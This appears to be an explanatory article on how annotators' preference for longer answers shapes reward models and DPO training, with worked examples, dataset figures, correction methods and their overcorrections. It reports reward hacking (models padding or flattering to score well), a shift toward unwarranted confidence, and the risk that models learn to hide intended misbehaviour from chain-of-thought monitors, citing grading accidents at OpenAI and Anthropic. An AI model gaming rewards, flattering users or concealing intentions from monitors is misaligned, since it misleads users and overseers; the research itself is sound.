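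The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) writes this as minimising the sum, over all pairs, of −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer). A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen answer is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind, so training pushes the scores towards the order the annotators chose.

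As Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO*, the formula treats every choice as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality. We can drop that assumption by giving length its own term:

P(A over B) = σ(a × (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B))

The weight a is how much a judge's choice depends on quality, and b is how much it depends on length. A judge with a = 0 either can't tell good answers from bad ones or doesn't try to.

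### A short right answer against a long wrong one

Suppose a short, correct answer is one unit higher in quality than a wrong answer that is one unit longer. Experts give quality a weight of 1.5 and ignore length, while non-experts give quality a weight of 0.2 and length a weight of 1.0. These weights are invented for illustration.

When the right answer is the shorter one, an expert picks it with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. For a non-expert, the effect of length (1.0) outweighs the effect of quality (0.2), so the probability is σ(−0.8), or 31%. The table also covers the case where the right answer is longer.

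| Judges | Pick the right answer when it is short | Pick the right answer when it is long |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82% | 82% |
| Non-experts | 31% | 77% |
| Pool with 30% experts | 46% | 78% |

A pool with 30% experts picks the short right answer 46% of the time, so it slightly favours the long wrong one. The developer would need about 37% experts to reach 50%. These results are sensitive to the weights. If non-experts weighed length at 0.5 instead of 1.0, the pool with 30% experts would pick the short right answer 54% of the time.

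If the developer trains one reward model on the pool's choices, with both kinds of pair equally common, the model reproduces the last row of the table by giving an answer 0.57 points for being right and 0.72 for being long. Trained on the experts' choices alone, it would give 1.5 points for being right and none for being long.

An answer that is both right and long still scores highest, so a wrong answer has no advantage on easy questions. On hard questions, the language model may not be able to find the right answer, but it can always write more. Lengthening a wrong answer then raises its score more than correcting it would.

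### How strongly people prefer longer answers

Measurements of this preference range from tiny to large. Oprea and Bâra analysed a dataset of about 169,000 pairs of conversations that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. The conversations annotators chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected averaged 940, a difference of about three words. These averages probably include the part of the conversation that both versions share, because each record contains the whole conversation. If so, the answers themselves are shorter, and the 16-character difference is a larger share of their length.

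Annotators may have responded to length even though the average difference was small. In most of these pairs, the two answers were about equally long, and such pairs provide little evidence of how annotators respond to length. When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model text length as a separate input, it predicted the annotators' choices in 75% of pairs, up from 72%.

Ferrara and colleagues looked specifically at pairs of unequal length in MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 identified annotators made 30,847 choices between model answers. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Annotators preferred the long answer about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Answers with visible formatting, such as headings or bullet points, did about as well (log-odds of 0.98).

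Some of that preference is presumably justified. Ferrara and colleagues estimated the length preference while also letting the model learn what else made answers win, and got about 0.7 to 0.8, or 67% to 69%. Even that estimate may partly reflect real differences in quality.

### How training enlarges a preference

The claim that training amplifies a slight skew in the data goes back to work from 2023 and 2024. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) credit Singhal and colleagues, among others, with showing that reward models' scores rise with length and that models trained on them become wordier. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of flaws in the scores but didn't eliminate it.

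The arithmetic of training explains how a slight preference can grow. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of writing an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). The number β sets how heavily the developer penalises drift from the original model. In the worked example, the long wrong answer scores 0.15 points more than the short right one. If the model was originally equally likely to write either, it will write the long wrong one this often after training:

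| Penalty for drifting (β) | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 95% |

With the penalty weight β at 1, the model writes the long wrong answer exactly as often as the annotators preferred it. With a weaker penalty, a 54 to 46 preference among annotators becomes a strong tendency in the model to write the long answer. If the reward model's score rises linearly with length, it can also favour answers longer than any the annotators saw.

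Ferrara and colleagues tested this by planting biases in simulated annotators. They ended each answer with a signature and made the annotators favour some names over others on average. When two answers differed only in the name, the annotators chose names associated with Black people about 67% of the time. The researchers then trained a small model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula. After training, the share of the model's signatures that used such names rose from 52% to 99%.

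With the real annotators in MultiPref, the effect was large but less extreme. DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 384 tokens in a model with half a billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 in one with eight billion. It hardly changed how often the models used formatting, though annotators liked formatting as much as length. The smaller model formatted 58% of its answers before training and 62% after, a difference within the noise. Equal preferences in the data can therefore change a model by different amounts, so we can't predict the size of a change from the annotators' choices alone.

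### Correcting for length

A developer can balance the data by length before training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, split pairs into two groups by whether the chosen answer was longer, then sampled from the groups more evenly. If the chosen answer were longer in 65% of pairs, their formula would reduce that share to 57% with its temperature set to 1, and closer to 50% with a higher temperature. A temperature below about 0.5 would make the imbalance worse. Balancing also discards some pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better. It depends only on which answer was longer, so a pair whose winner had ten extra words counts the same as one whose winner had three hundred.

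Another option is to subtract a length term from the score, though with real data nobody knows the correct amount to subtract. In the worked example, subtracting 0.72 points per unit of length would make the reward model rank answers by quality alone. Subtracting 1.5 would penalise length so heavily that a short wrong answer would beat a long right one.

The effect of the subtraction also depends on where it happens. Zhang and colleagues subtract a term proportional to the length difference both when training the reward model and when using its scores. As they print the formulas, the two steps cancel out, because a reward model that can detect length will learn to add back whatever the training formula subtracts. The final differences will be the same as without any correction. The correction might still help if training ends before the reward model has fully adjusted. A more reliable approach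 is to add a length bonus to the formula during training, to account for choices people made because of length, and leave it out when scoring.

Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, adds one number per annotator for how much that person favours long answers. When an annotator who strongly favours length picks the longer answer, the choice has less effect on training, because her bias already explains part of it. When she picks the shorter one, the choice has more effect. On MultiPref, the method removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. A single number for all annotators worked about as well as individual ones, so a developer who doesn't know who made which choice can still use the method.

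Ferrara and colleagues prove that this method can estimate how annotators' biases differ from one another but not how large their shared bias is, however much data the developer collects. If every annotator prefers long answers, the data fit equally well whether long answers are better or everyone has the same bias. The developer has to decide between these explanations, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a few judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. Experts may not be suitable, because the graduates in Wu and Aji's study liked longer answers about as much as the crowd workers did.

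Removing the length preference also doesn't give annotators the knowledge they lack. If the non-experts in the worked example ignored length but still weighed quality at only 0.2, the pool would pick the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 82% for experts alone. That is enough for a reward model to rank the right answer higher, but another feature that non-experts like, such as a confident tone, could easily reverse that ranking.

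### Overcorrection

Some recent reward models have overcorrected and are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on primary school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a concise right answer of about 171 words, and a wordy version of the right answer of about 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was concise or wordy.

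When the right and wrong answers were about the same length, the oldest reward model did no better than chance at scoring the right one higher, but it often did so when the right answer was wordy. Several newer models were less likely to score the right answer higher when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. Their developers had chosen the training data to eliminate the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by finding and removing the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates wordy answers from concise ones.

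A check on the corrected scores can miss overcorrection if it mixes answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that adjusts each score according to the answer's length. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four most advanced reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers. Comparisons within a prompt matter more because a language model in training always chooses between answers to the same prompt.

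Ferrara and colleagues found similar problems with two earlier corrections for DPO, R-DPO and SamPO. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but the model then predicted annotators' choices worse on pairs of unequal length than on other pairs. The researchers took this as a sign that it now preferred short answers too much. With SamPO, the model's answers were longer than with no correction.

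### When the pressure moves to another bias

Even a method that corrects for length properly may leave the language model other ways to score well with the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with three billion parameters, running the training four times each with no length penalty, a smaller penalty per token and a larger one.

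| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither stated confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues' findings support the second point, since all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure".

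The length penalty made answers 17% shorter but lowered trivia accuracy by 15 points, a large loss for that reduction in length. It isn't clear that all of the loss came from pressure moving to confidence, since confidence rose only four points. The model may instead have had less room to work out the answer before giving it. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Ferrara and colleagues found that penalizing length with R-DPO made formatting more common. At its published strength, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length, and the share with formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. Correcting for length might also affect flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than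 those that didn't, so a developer who rewards brevity could end up rewarding flattery. In the length-penalty experiment itself, though, there was no significant change in how often the model gave in to the user.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone and no other had replaced it. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show this, because later training produces different answers. They recommend training a model with the corrected scores, or having it write many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and then checking its answers for confidence and flattery as well as length. This takes more work than testing the reward model alone.

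### Whether model judges share the preference

Developers also use language models to compare answers, and some of these judges prefer longer ones, as Saito and colleagues reported in 2023. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the last two figures are compatible with no preference. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges nearly always preferred the complete answer. Replacing annotators with a model can therefore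 reduce the length preference or keep it, depending on the model. The five models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether anyone scores the chain of thought

A preference for length can directly shape only the text that someone scores. In reinforcement learning, developers generally score the final answer, and the chain of thought changes only because some reasoning leads to better-scoring answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this is useful for safety because a model's chain of thought may reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned not to show in its answers, and an automated monitor can look for it. If developers also scored the chain of thought, the model might learn to hide such intentions there too.

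OpenAI said in May 2026 that it still aimed to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, after finding that it had graded them by accident. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the chains had become less useful for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the safety research organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. According to the review, the graders were language models that scored transcripts, and these scores influenced the reward.

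Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that it had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training its Mythos model. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

If developers keep to this aim, an annotator's liking for long reasoning shouldn't directly lengthen the chain of thought. It can still affect the explanation in the final answer, the part most users read and annotators usually compare. Rewarding long explanations might also lengthen the chain indirectly, if the model plans its explanation there. When developers score answers against a key, annotators' preferences don't affect the score.

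The accidents show that these boundaries sometimes fail, but the graders that saw OpenAI's chains were language models, not people. Whether their grading made the chains longer would depend on their preferences, and Soumik's judges didn't agree on whether longer was better.
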